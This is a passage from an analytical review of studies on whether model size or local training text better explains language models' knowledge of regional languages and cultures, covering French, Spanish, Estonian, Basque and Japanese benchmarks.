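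Even a perfectly stable order would not show that coverage is the cause, because all the models answered the same questions. If Gemini wrote harder questions about Centre-Val de Loire, every group would do worse there, whatever its training data contained. This could easily happen, since the questions for each region come from different documents.

The mix of topics could explain such a difference. Demography is the hardest topic, with an average score of 50%, and government institutions are the easiest, with 68%. Demography makes up 15% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire and 5% of those on Île-de-France, while institutions make up 4% and 13%. If the models' score on each topic were the same in every region, they would average 57.6% on Île-de-France and 55.7% on Centre-Val de Loire. The gap would then be about 2 points instead of the 12 observed, so the mix of topics explains only a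 small part of the difference.

The vocabulary questions suggest that questions on the same topic also differ in difficulty from one region to another. Without solved examples, Luciole-23B gets 95% of the 20 vocabulary questions on Bourgogne-Franche-Comté right and 47% of the 17 on Centre-Val de Loire. Gemma 3 12B gets 100% and 29%. It seems unlikely that the models' training data covers the two regions' words so unequally. The Loire valley is traditionally reputed to speak standard French, so it may have few distinctive words to ask about, which would make the questions obscure or doubtful.

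Corsica is also hard to explain by coverage. It has by far the smallest population of the 13 regions, and probably less text than Occitanie or Provence, but it comes second in every group. People may write an unusual amount about it, or it may be easy to tell apart from the other regions in the wrong answers because it is an island with its own language and history.

Researchers could settle this by giving the questions to French people without internet access, to see whether they find the same regions hard, or by counting how much text about each region is in a public corpus such as Luciole's. The paper does neither. Comparing models would also help, because question difficulty alone can't explain why one model does better on one region and another model does better on a different one. Without solved examples, Luciole-8B is 2 points behind Qwen3.5 9B overall, but 4 points ahead on Corsica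 and 9 behind on Normandy. Corsica has 107 questions and Normandy 204, so differences like these could be chance.

### Seven varieties of Spanish

Spanish is a better test because researchers have estimated how much text each country produces. CEREAL, a collection of Spanish web documents sorted by country, has 48.8 billion tokens from Spain, 12.8 billion from Argentina and 10.8 billion from Mexico, although Mexico has far more speakers than either of the others. At the low end, it has 20 million tokens from Equatorial Guinea.

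*Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. For each of seven varieties of Spanish, the researchers told the model where it was from and asked it to choose the most natural option. For example, "vístete y córrele" ("get dressed and run") is natural in Mexico and Central America, while speakers elsewhere would say "vístete y corre".

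All nine models did best on the Spanish of Spain, averaging 22.7 correct answers out of 30, compared with between 13.6 and 16.6 for the other six varieties. The researchers found a correlation of 0.94 between the average score for each variety and the number of words from its countries in CEREAL, which looks like strong support for the data explanation.

Most of that correlation comes from Spain, which has by far the most text and the highest score. Among the other six varieties, the correlation is only about 0.4, which could be chance with so few points. Mexico and Central America together have about 12 billion tokens, twice as many as Chile, but the models did worse on their variety. Spain may also have an advantage besides the amount of text, for example if its forms are more common in textbooks or in other countries' writing.

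Extra training in Spanish brought no visible gain. Occiglot, a 7B model for Spanish and English, got 101 of the 210 answers right across the seven varieties, while Mistral 7B got 103. A stronger general model did help, especially outside Spain. GPT-4o mini got 28 questions right for Spain and GPT-4o got 29, but for the Andean countries the score rose from 14 to 21. If GPT-4o is much larger than GPT-4o mini, as the names suggest, this would fit the idea that size partly makes up for scarce text. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the size or training data of either model.

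All of these differences are uncertain because there were only 30 questions. The published points also contain at least one error. Wrong answers reduce the score, yet Llama 3.2 3B is listed with 12.35 points for Antillean Spanish despite only 10 correct answers, so counts of correct answers are safer to compare.

### Spanish words in 21 countries

In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, Kawasaki (2026) tested the effect of the amount of text more directly, on a much larger set of words. The correct answers come from VARILEX, a database of 9,057 words for 934 things, in which local linguists marked the words that are common in each country. For a car, Spain mainly uses "coche", while Argentina uses "auto", "automóvil" and "coche".

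Ten models took two tests. In the yes/no test, with 10,164 questions, a model had to say whether people in a country usually use a certain word. In the multiple-choice test, with 16,637 questions, it saw all the words for a thing and had to pick every one that is common there. The multiple-choice score is the Jaccard coefficient J, the number of words in both the model's answer and the correct set divided by the number in either, with a correction for chance:

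J_adj = (J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J])

E[J] is the overlap expected from random choices. VARILEX has six words for a car. If a model picks "coche" and "carro" for Spain, one of the two is right, so J = 1/2. For two random picks out of six, the study's approximate formula gives E[J] = 0.125 (the exact average is 0.167), so the adjusted score is 0.43, compared with 1 for a perfect answer.

Spain again came first for eight of the ten models in the yes/no test and nine in the multiple-choice test. Kawasaki then used regression to test two possible predictors of each model's score in a country: the number of tokens in CEREAL, on a logarithmic scale, and how much the country's vocabulary differs from Spain's. The number of tokens was generally the stronger predictor in the yes/no test, and the vocabulary difference in the multiple-choice test.

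Equatorial Guinea fits both findings. It has the least text of the 21 countries but a vocabulary fairly close to Spain's. On average it came last in the yes/no test and third in the multiple-choice test. A model could do well on the multiple-choice test by answering as if the speaker came from Spain, so the high rank may not reflect any knowledge of Equatorial Guinea.

The yes/no result is weaker support for the data explanation than it seems, because several models answered no to almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the words it should have accepted and scored zero in 15 countries. The two predictors together explained the most variation in the lowest-scoring models. Much of the apparent effect of text may therefore reflect when a model that usually answers no will answer yes.

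Chile is the most striking exception. It has the fourth-largest amount of text, 6.6 billion tokens, but every model scored lowest there in the multiple-choice test. Those scores, between 0.125 and 0.152, are close to the 0.137 that always picking the first few options scores across all countries. Kawasaki takes this to mean that plenty of text may not be enough when a country's vocabulary is distinctive.

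Another explanation is that the reference answers for Chile contain errors. GPT-4o beats Qwen2.5 7B by at least 0.09 in every other country but by only 0.03 in Chile. This small gap is odd because GPT-4o missed only one of the ten Chilean vocabulary questions in the test by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues. Kawasaki says that errors in the database may explain some of the differences between countries. Such errors would also make distance from Spain seem more important than it is, because the same labels determine both the distance and the correct answers. If linguists had marked the wrong words for Chile, its vocabulary would look more distant from Spain's and the models' answers would look worse.

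The study also allows one comparison of size within a family. In the multiple-choice test of each country's words, Gemma 4 31B beat Gemma 4 12B for all 21 countries, including those with very little text. Its lead was 0.09 for Spain and averaged 0.05 for the other countries.

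## Estonian and Basque: local training added to small and large models

Most of the French and Spanish comparisons were between different companies' models, which differed in both size and training data. The Estonian and Basque studies were closer to experiments because researchers trained Meta's general Llama 3.1 models further on local text and compared them with the originals. The Estonian team adapted only small models. The Basque team adapted both the 8B and 70B versions, so its results separate the effect of size from the effect of local text.

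### Seven tests from Estonian sources

Estonian has about a million native speakers. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, tested 26 chat models and six base models on seven tests, all built from Estonian sources without machine translation:

- **Exams:** 1,614 multiple-choice questions from national school exams in seven subjects, including physics, history and Estonian as a second language.
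- **Trivia:** 800 multiple-choice questions from a board game, most of them specific to Estonia. One asks which island usually hosts the Nargen Opera's concerts (Naissaar).
- **Word forms:** 1,400 tasks on Estonian's 14 noun cases. The genitive of "kollane päevalill" (yellow sunflower), for example, is "kollase päevalille".
- **Word meanings:** 1,000 definitions, for which the model must supply the word.
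- **Grammar:** sentences by native and non-native students, which the model must correct.
- **News:** radio stories to summarize in a sentence or two.
- **Speaker names:** transcripts of radio news, from which the model must list everyone who speaks.

The mean score leaves out the speaker test because some models failed it completely. The grammar score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of single-character edits between the model's sentence and the correct one, so one wrong letter halves the score. No chat model scores above 40 out of 100 on grammar or above 16 on news, and most of the differences in the mean come from the other four tests.

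These are the averages for each class of chat model, out of 100. The small class leaves out one model tuned on Estonian.

| Class | Models | Mean score | Exams | Trivia | Word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 7 | 57 | 88 | 72 | 87 |
| Large open (235B and up) | 5 | 48 | 84 | 56 | 71 |
| Medium open (27B to 120B) | 7 | 38 | 77 | 48 | 42 |
| Small open (up to 12B) | 6 | 30 | 59 | 40 | 29 |

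Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mean score, 63.8. The best open model, Kimi-K2, has a trillion parameters and scored 53.3. Lillepalu and Alumäe found that mean scores clearly rose with size among the open models, and that the link was closest on exams and trivia, which depend on factual knowledge. Models of similar size differed more on the language tests, and the researchers attributed this to differences in training data.

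To check whether the scores matched users' preferences, they also had people compare 12 models' answers to 57 open-ended questions, ten of them about Estonia. Exam scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.86 and word-meaning scores at 0.80, but grammar scores correlated at only 0.48 and news scores at 0.44. The benchmark predicts fairly well which models people like, with some odd exceptions. For instance, people preferred Llama 3.1 70B to the 405B version, and Gemma 2 27B to GPT-4o.

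### A small model above the trend line

Two models don't fit the trend between size and score. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 37.2, which is low for its size. Its exam and trivia scores were normal for a medium-sized model, but it got only 36% of the word forms right. Its training data may have included little Estonian. It is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 5B parameters per token, but the trend line is based on all 120B.

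The other exception lies well above the line. It is an August 2025 prototype from EstLLM, a project to adapt open models to Estonian, and is based on Llama 3.1 8B. Because it belongs to the Llama 3.1 family, its scores can be set beside those of the original models:

| Llama 3.1 chat models | 8B | 70B | 405B | 8B tuned on Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 54.2 | 76.0 | 81.7 | 57.5 |
| Trivia | 38.5 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.6 |
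| Word forms | 9.9 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Word meanings | 13.2 | 30.6 | 41.0 | 32.7 |
| Grammar | 18.9 | 19.9 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| News | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| Mean | 24.4 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 45.4 |

Estonian training raised the 8B model's mean score above the 70B's and nearly to that of the 405B, which is 50 times larger. The gain varied widely by task, and more than half of it came from word forms alone. On exams, the training added 3 points, while going from 8B to 70B added 22. On trivia, the Estonian-trained 8B model beat both larger versions.

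One model above a trend line is only suggestive, partly because the line runs through models from many makers. Tuning also changed more than the amount of Estonian. Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) describe in *EstLLM* how the project made its later models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 48 billion tokens. Only about a fifth of these were Estonian, and the rest were mainly English, code, mathematics and question-and-answer texts. They then tuned the model on 766,000 instructions and answers, some of them written by the larger Gemma 3 27B. That set included 46,000 answers from linguists to questions about Estonian usage, and a grammar-correction dataset that may overlap with the benchmark's grammar test. If the prototype had similar training, some of its lead may come from practice on the tested skills.

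Dorkin and colleagues turned the word-form test into multiple choice, and tuning raised the later chat model's score from 41.7% to 57.8%, a much smaller gain than the prototype's 71 points. Choosing the right form is easier than writing it, so Llama probably knew more Estonian grammar than its 9.9% score suggests. On exams, the later model gained 13 points, compared with the prototype's 3.

Most of that exam gain came from a step that used no new Estonian text. The team calculated how Meta's chat training had changed the parameters of the base model, and added half of that change to its own model:

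θ′ = θ + 0.5 (θ_chat − θ_base)

Before the step to restore its instruction-following skill, the Estonian model scored 50.9% on the exam, barely above the original Llama's 50.0%. Afterwards it scored 63.3%. A regional model with good local training can therefore still do badly on exams because it has lost some of the original model's skill at following instructions.

The base models, before any chat training, show the effect of the Estonian text more clearly. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 54.0% to 69.5% on eight Estonian tests after training on a mix of Estonian text, English, code and mathematics. Training on the Estonian text alone gave 64.1%, about two-thirds of the gain, although that run was also shorter. The choice of Estonian text mattered more than the amount. In Estonian-only training, 8.6 billion tokens from the Estonian National Corpus gave slightly better results than 15.9 billion from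 the web corpus FineWeb2, which contained many badly machine-translated pages. Going through the Estonian text a second and third time added less than a point.

Dorkin and colleagues gave the same training to Apertus 8B, whose original corpus was about 40% non-English. Apertus began almost 10 points ahead of Llama in Estonian and ended 1.5 points behind. The composition of the original corpus made a large difference at first, but a fairly small amount of further training removed it.

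The project also ran a public website where people compared anonymous answers in Estonian. The final 8B model scored 1384, against 1358 for Llama 3.1 405B and 1281 for Llama 3.1 70B. It shares first rank among the open models with DeepSeek-V3 (1457), but only because its score is based on 110 votes and has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. Its lead over the 70B model is just large enough to be convincing. These results don't show how the same training would affect a larger model, because the team ran all its experiments at 8B.

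### Basque text for an 8B and a 70B model

That comparison exists for Basque, a language unrelated to any other, with about a thousandth as much web text as English. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of three ingredients to find the best way to build a Basque chat model.

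The first was 4.3 million Basque documents (about 3.5 billion tokens), mainly from news sites, Wikipedia and web crawls. The second was a set of instructions with answers, which Llama wrote in English and a Basque-trained version of Llama translated. The researchers used Llama for this to avoid bringing in knowledge from a stronger model. The third was the starting model, which was either Llama's base model, the same model after continued pretraining on Basque, or Meta's finished chat model.

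Basque text improved scores more than Basque instructions did. On 14 Basque tests, the original chat model averaged 51.8%. Adding translated Basque instructions without the text raised the average to 56.8%, while adding the text without instructions raised it to 62.7%. Adding both the text and English instructions gave 64.2%. The same combination gave 60.9% when training started from the base model, so teaching Basque to a finished chat model worked better than teaching the language and chat skills at once.

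The researchers then applied one of their best recipes, the chat model with Basque text and English instructions, to Llama 3.1 70B. The fair comparison is with the 8B model trained in the same way. These are the averages on the nine tests in their main comparison, with the differences added:

| Average score | Without Basque training | With Basque training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
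| 8B | 50.8 | 62.3 | +11.5 |
| 70B | 68.1 | 77.5 | +9.5 |
| Gain from size | +17.3 | +15.3 | −2.0 |

Basque training adds about 10 points at either size, and the larger model scores about 16 points higher with or without that training. The −2.0 in the corner is the interaction, the larger model's gain from training minus the smaller model's (9.46 − 11.49, before rounding). It would be zero if the effects of size and training simply added up, and strongly negative if a bigger model made local text unnecessary. At −2 points, the effects are close to additive, and the best model needs both size and local training.

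The 16 and the 10 compare a nearly ninefold increase in parameters with 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, which the models went through four times, so they don't show that size matters more than data. More text, or a smaller step in size, could reverse the order. Llama had also seen some Basque already, so the first column doesn't show what happens with none. Two smaller weaknesses are that each cell comes from a single training run and that each size of model learned from English instructions it had generated itself, so the 70B probably had slightly better ones.

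### Where size wins and where Basque text wins

The average hides a large difference between tests. In this table, the last column is the interaction for each one:

| Test in Basque | 8B | 8B + Basque | 70B | 70B + Basque | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local trivia | 45.0 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 77.7 | +3.9 |
| Language proficiency | 34.1 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 68.0 | +5.7 |
| General trivia (EusTrivia) | 45.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 74.2 | −4.4 |
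| Global trivia | 67.1 | 74.6 | 83.5 | 87.4 | −3.6 |
| Public exams (EusExams) | 46.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 71.6 | −1.5 |
| Advanced reading | 49.7 | 59.7 | 72.2 | 79.0 | −3.1 |
| Reading (Belebele) | 73.9 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 91.0 | −4.2 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 50.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 | 68.9 | −6.3 |
| School mathematics | 45.6 | 54.0 | 76.4 | 80.0 | −4.8 |

The 70B model without Basque training beats the 8B model with it on seven of the nine tests, including school mathematics, where it leads by 22 points. The Basque-trained 8B model leads on the other two, by 12 points on local trivia and by 9 on language proficiency. It also does better on three tests outside this table, by 11 points on Basque grammar and by 1 to 2 points on common sense.

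Whether model size or training data matters more depends on the task. The larger general model would be a better Basque mathematics tutor than the small adapted one, but a worse guide to Basque culture. The adapted 70B model beats both, but training it took about 16,000 GPU hours, eight times as many as the adapted 8B.

The 70B gains more than the 8B from the same Basque documents only in local trivia (24 points against 20) and language proficiency (24 against 19), the same two tests on which the adapted 8B beats the original 70B. On the general tests, the 70B already does well and has less to gain from Basque text. These results fit the weak claim better than the strong one. Size alone doesn't supply the missing facts, but a larger model seems to learn more of them from the same text.

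### Local knowledge, in Basque and in English

The local and global trivia come from *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of 4,756 questions originally written in Basque, with three options each. About half are about the Basque Country, such as the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota. The rest are of wider interest, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Both halves cover the same eight categories and come from the same sources, which makes them easier to compare.

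Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about 33% right. Corrected for guessing, the original 8B model scores about 17% on the local questions and the original 70B about 30%. Basque training raises these scores to 48% and 67%.

Some of that gain could come from understanding the questions better rather than knowing more about the Basque Country. Professional translators produced an English version of the questions, which helps to separate the two. Sainz and colleagues found that Basque training raised the local score on the English version from 50.5% to 62.0% at 8B and from 57.0% to 74.7% at 70B. The models had learned the facts from Basque text and could use them in English. The English gains are 57% as large as the Basque gains at 8B and 73% as large at 70B, so most of the improvement seems to come from knowledge. The adapted 8B model still beats the original 70B model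 in English, by 5 points.

Etxaniz and colleagues had already found much the same with the older Llama 2, at three sizes. These are their scores on the local questions in English:

| Llama 2 | Original | With Basque training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.5 | 47.7 | +6.2 |
| 13B | 43.6 | 56.6 | +13.0 |
| 70B | 49.1 | 62.6 | +13.5 |

The two larger models again gained more from Basque text than the smallest, the 7B. The 7B also lost the most on the global questions, dropping 11 points while the others dropped 3 or 4. Llama 3.1 showed a similar but smaller difference. On the eight English tests other than local trivia, Basque training lowered the 8B model's scores by an average of 4.7 points and the 70B's by less than one. Larger models apparently have more capacity to learn about a region without getting worse at other things.

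When Etxaniz and colleagues asked the local questions in Basque, increasing the size of the original Llama 2 made almost no difference. The 7B model scored 34.9%, the 13B 34.1% and the 70B 37.4%, all close to chance. The 70B model's English score shows that it had learned some of the answers in training, but it could hardly use them in Basque. Llama 3 70B, which is the same size but was trained on much more text, scored 57.4%. Size can't explain that 20-point gain, but the extra text may not explain all of it, because Meta also made other changes between the two generations.

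The training data may have included the quiz questions, since both the quiz and the Basque training text came largely from websites. Etxaniz and colleagues searched Google for the exact wording of some questions and found no matches, and the sites they had collected the quiz from were no longer online. This makes contamination unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Memorizing the Basque questions would also help less on the English version, where the gains were still large.

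### GPT-4o, Claude and the Basque public

Sainz and colleagues also compared their models with late-2024 versions of two proprietary ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 85.5% on the nine tests and GPT-4o 81.5%, compared with 77.5% for the adapted 70B model. On local trivia, the adapted 70B (77.7%) beat GPT-4o (74.8%) but not Claude (80.5%). Neither developer is known to have trained its model specially for Basque, so local training isn't the only way to acquire local knowledge. Either size or data could explain Claude's lead.

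The team then held a 14-day public evaluation in which about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote their own prompts and gave 12,890 verdicts on pairs of anonymous answers, judging content and language separately. Prizes for activity attracted some cheaters, whom the organizers banned.

| Preference score | Overall | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 |
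| 70B + Basque | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 |
| 8B + Basque | 1038 | 1031 | 1036 |
| Original 8B | 722 | 766 | 783 |

The adapted 70B matches both proprietary models in language quality. Basque training added 316 points to the 8B model's overall score, while going from the adapted 8B to the adapted 70B added 103. Local training therefore seems to matter even more to users than it does in the tests, probably because bad Basque spoils an answer whatever its content. The larger size improved content (96 points) more than language (47).

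The Basque comparison didn't include the original 70B, so the two-by-two comparison is incomplete. People on the Estonian website preferred the adapted 8B to the original Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that Basque users might have done the same. However, the Estonian and Basque training recipes differ, and the kinds of question people asked may differ too.

### Newer Basque models

EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* describes a project that began on European supercomputers in February 2026. It reports that the adapted model, Latxa, is still the best open model for Basque and is close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models are now several generations old, and Latxa needs further development to compete with the best closed models, according to the same description. The claim about Latxa's rank comes from the project's own backers,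 so it deserves some caution.

General open models may also be catching up. The blogger xezpeleta, who maintains EvalEU, a ranking of open models in Basque, wrote in 2026 that new versions of Qwen and Gemma were getting noticeably better at the language. Meanwhile, developers have applied local training to newer base models, producing a version of Latxa based on Qwen3 and a separate Basque model called Kimu.

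Starting from a Basque-trained model may not always be necessary. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) built models that answer questions about images in Basque, starting from either Llama 3.1's chat model or the Basque-trained Latxa. They found that the ordinary Llama was a good enough basis, and that about 20% Basque in the image-and-text training data was enough for solid results. Both versions did get Basque examples at that stage, so local data still played a part. Describing a picture also requires far less knowledge of the Basque Country than a local quiz does, so earlier training on Basque text may have had less to add.

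## Thirty-five models tested in Japanese and English: which abilities depend on local text

The Basque experiments separated size from local text within one family of models. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern across many families by testing 35 models in Japanese and English and working out which scores rise and fall together. They concluded that facts about Japan and translation into Japanese depend on Japanese text, while school subjects, arithmetic and programming carry over from English. Later studies mostly support this division. But they measured training as a model's size multiplied by its amount of text, so their results can't show which of the two matters more.

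### The models and the tests

The models have 6B to 72B parameters. Eleven are mainly English, such as Llama 3, and four are multilingual. Fifteen began as English models and were then further pretrained on Japanese text. Seven of these are the team's own Swallow models. The last five were trained from scratch on corpora that were about half Japanese, with 130 billion to 1,050 billion Japanese tokens.

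All 35 are base models. The researchers left out instruction-tuned versions because tuning on particular tasks can raise test scores by itself, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

Ten of the 19 tests are in Japanese and nine are in English. Three of the Japanese tests, on academic subjects, school arithmetic and programming, are translated from English. Two others, NIILC and JEMHopQA, contain questions based on the Japanese Wikipedia, some about Japan's history, geography and well-known people. The remaining Japanese tests include reading comprehension, common sense, summarization and translation in both directions.

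### Which scores rise and fall together

Saito and colleagues calculated the correlation between the 35 models' scores on every pair of tests. The correlation between the English and Japanese versions of the same test was 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for programming. A model that programs well from English instructions almost always programs well from Japanese ones.

On most of the English tests, models with higher scores tended to score slightly lower on NIILC, a set of questions about Japan. Scores for translation from English into Japanese had almost no correlation with scores on the English tests.

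Saito and colleagues infer that a developer doesn't need Japanese text to improve a model's arithmetic, programming or academic knowledge in Japanese. The correlations don't quite support that, because the models could rank in nearly the same order in both languages, as they do, even if Japanese training added a few points to the Japanese scores. Among the smaller models, those with continued pretraining on Japanese tended to beat the English ones on most of the Japanese tests, though not in arithmetic or programming. The researchers also reviewed earlier reports on other languages, in which five of the seven results on academic subjects showed a gain from local text and two showed no change.

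The English models were also trained on some Japanese. The researchers estimate that Llama 3's training data included about 15 billion tokens of it, roughly four times as much text as the Basque team collected. Arithmetic may carry over so well because this training already enabled the models to interpret the questions, which might not be the case for a language with much less text.

### From 19 scores to two abilities

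To find out how many separate abilities lie behind the 19 scores, the researchers used principal component analysis. It works in three steps:

1. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Otherwise the tests with the widest range of scores would dominate.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 19 scores that differs most between models. This is the first component, and the weights are its loadings.
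3. Find the weighted sum that differs most among those uncorrelated with the first. This is the second component, and later ones follow in the same way.

The first four components accounted for 65.2%, 15.4%, 7.0% and 3.2% of the variation between models. Four numbers per model therefore reproduce about 91% of the variation in the 19 scores.

The researchers repeated the analysis on the 20 models trained from scratch, with much the same result. These are some of the loadings from that version:

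| Test | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects, English | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Academic subjects, Japanese | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic, Japanese | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Translation, Japanese to English | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Translation, English to Japanese | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Questions on Japan (NIILC) | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Questions on Japan (JEMHopQA) | 0.06 | 0.48 |

Sixteen of the 19 tests load between 0.22 and 0.28 on the first component, which is why Saito and colleagues call it general ability. The other three barely contribute to it but dominate the second component, which they call Japanese ability. A model one standard deviation above average in general ability should score about 1.0 standard deviation above average on the English academic test but 0.2 standard deviations below average on NIILC. A model one standard deviation above average in Japanese ability should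 score about 0.1 below average on the academic test and 1.0 above on NIILC.

Translation out of Japanese depends on the first two components, while translation into Japanese depends almost entirely on the second, probably because writing good Japanese takes more exposure to the language than understanding it does. The third component covers arithmetic and programming in both languages, and the fourth has no clear meaning.

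The names of the components are partly a matter of choice. When the researchers used another method, which lets the factors correlate, the first factor looked like English ability instead of general ability. A separate Japanese factor appeared with both methods, so that result is more secure.

### Parameters multiplied by tokens

The next step was to connect these abilities to training. The computation needed to train a model is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Saito and colleagues dropped the constant and counted only the tokens in one language, which gives a compute budget for language l:

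budget = N × D_l

They then compared the logarithm of this budget with each model's scores on the two components, excluding models whose makers had published too little about their training data.

| Correlation with | General ability | Japanese ability |
|---|---|---|
| English budget | 0.916 | 0.164 |
| Japanese budget | weak | 0.779 |

Both budgets contain the same N, so the difference between 0.779 and 0.164 has to come from the language of the text. A large model with a large English budget and a small Japanese one tends to have little Japanese ability. This is good evidence that Japanese text is needed.

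However, the correlation of 0.164 is less striking than it looks. The method makes the two components uncorrelated, and the English budget is very strongly correlated with the first, so its correlation with the second couldn't have been much above 0.4, whatever the models had learned. The near-zero loadings of the Japan questions on general ability are better evidence, because the method doesn't force them to be small.

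Among models trained from scratch, the correlations were 0.923 for English and again 0.779 for Japanese. The researchers take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend on continued pretraining. But the Japanese figure comes from only ten models, five Japanese and five versions of Llama. Every Japanese model has a larger Japanese budget than every Llama model, so much of the correlation may just be the difference between these two groups. The Llama budgets also rest on an assumption that 0.1% of the training text was Japanese.

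The larger problem is that the budget can't separate size from data. Take a model with 7B parameters trained on 1 trillion Japanese tokens, and another with 70B parameters trained on 100 billion:

- 7 × 10⁹ × 1 × 10¹² = 7 × 10²¹
- 70 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ = 7 × 10²¹

Sarashina2-7B was trained on about 1,050 billion Japanese tokens, and Swallow 70B, which has ten times the parameters, on about 102 billion. The study calculates a model's budget by multiplying its parameters by its Japanese tokens, which gives 7.4 × 10²¹ for Sarashina2-7B and 7.1 × 10²¹ for Swallow 70B. Because these budgets are nearly equal, the study's fitted line predicts nearly the same Japanese ability for both models. This measure assumes that doubling the parameters is worth as much as doubling the text, which is the point in dispute. The scaling law of Longpre and colleagues avoids this assumption by giving size and data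 separate terms, but it predicts loss, not knowledge of Japan.

The 25 models in the Japanese comparison were trained on between 2 billion and 1,050 billion Japanese tokens, a factor of 525, while their sizes vary only tenfold. Most of the variation in the budget therefore comes from the amount of Japanese text, which probably accounts for most of the correlation too. However, this set of models could also hide an effect of size, because none of the six 70B models was trained on more than 115 billion Japanese tokens. The researchers published all their scores, so anyone could fit N and D_l separately, though six large models would give only a rough answer.

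Other evidence suggests that size matters for facts. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that size explained about 81% of the variation in models' stored factual knowledge, but only about 50% of the variation in their linguistic competence. If that holds for facts about Japan, a larger model should learn more of them from the same Japanese text, as the larger models did in Basque.

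### A harder test of knowledge about Japan

NIILC and JEMHopQA draw on Wikipedia, so a model may do well on them simply because its training data included the Japanese Wikipedia. To avoid this, Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2025), in *JamC-QA*, had eleven people write multiple-choice questions about Japan from scratch. The writers could check facts in sources such as Wikipedia but were told not to base questions on them. One question is where people read the characters 神戸 as "Kanbe". The answer is a district of Tahara in Aichi Prefecture, not the far better-known city of Kobe, which is written with the same characters.

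The researchers removed questions that at least four of eight weak models answered correctly, which left 1,045 with four options each. They tested eight large models, including these six:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | mainly English | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | mainly English | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.1 70B plus Japanese text | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | multilingual | 54.4% |
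| Sarashina2 70B | Japanese, from scratch | 68.1% |
| llm-jp-3 172B (beta) | Japanese, from scratch | 49.1% |

The first three rows partly separate the effects of model size and training data, which the compute budget combines. Going from 70B to 405B added 12.7 points, while continued pretraining mainly in Japanese added 18.3 without changing the 70B size. Extra training on local text therefore did more than a nearly sixfold increase in size. But size also helped a good deal, which is surprising given the near-zero loadings in Saito's analysis. On an easier Japanese test of common sense, the 70B and 405B versions of Llama scored almost the same, so the effect of size can disappear when a test is too easy.

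Sarashina2 does best, but Oka and colleagues work for SB Intuitions, the company that makes it. The comparison between Llama and Swallow doesn't have this conflict of interest. llm-jp-3 scores low even though it is large and trained chiefly for Japanese, so those two traits don't guarantee a high score. It was still a beta version, and the amount or quality of its data may explain the result.

The Swallow team has since used the same test to measure the effect of local training on newer models. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) reports training two OpenAI models further on 400 billion tokens, nearly half Japanese web text, followed by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Scores on JamC-QA rose by 13.0 points for the 20B model and almost as much, 11.4 points, for the 120B. According to Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), a similar recipe with 200 billion tokens added only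 3.6 to 4.6 points to three Qwen3 models. Qwen3 may have had more knowledge of Japan to begin with, but the smaller amount of text could also explain the difference.

These gains reflect the whole training process, so the later tuning might have caused some of them. To check, the team tested its 8B Qwen model after each stage. Tuning after continued pretraining changed scores on JamC-QA and translation little, and mainly improved science, mathematics and programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) found the same for knowledge of yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. Continued pretraining on Japanese text seemed to be the key step, while instruction tuning greatly improved conversation but only slightly improved knowledge of yokai.

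Other recent results fit the division between local and transferable abilities. *ATD-Trans* (2026) reports that models with extra Japanese training generally translated travel writing better than English-centered ones, apparently because they knew more about Japanese places. It also reports that larger models did better. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Qwen3-8B, which is strong in English and Chinese, also does well on the Japanese academic test. In *JOR-Bench* (2026), which covers planning and optimization problems, accuracy was broadly similar in Japanese and English, and larger models did better in both.

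Saito and colleagues expect other languages to show the same division between abilities that depend on local text and abilities that transfer across languages. This seems plausible for local facts, since *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that models often fail to transfer knowledge from one language to another. Whether the other abilities transfer is less certain for languages with much less text than Japanese.

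### A regression over 204 languages

Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel (2024), in *Beyond Data Quantity*, instead treated size and data as separate variables. They tested 14 models from three families, Bloom, BloomZ and XGLM, on 204 languages. The models had to name the topic of a sentence or translate it into English, given either no solved examples or two.

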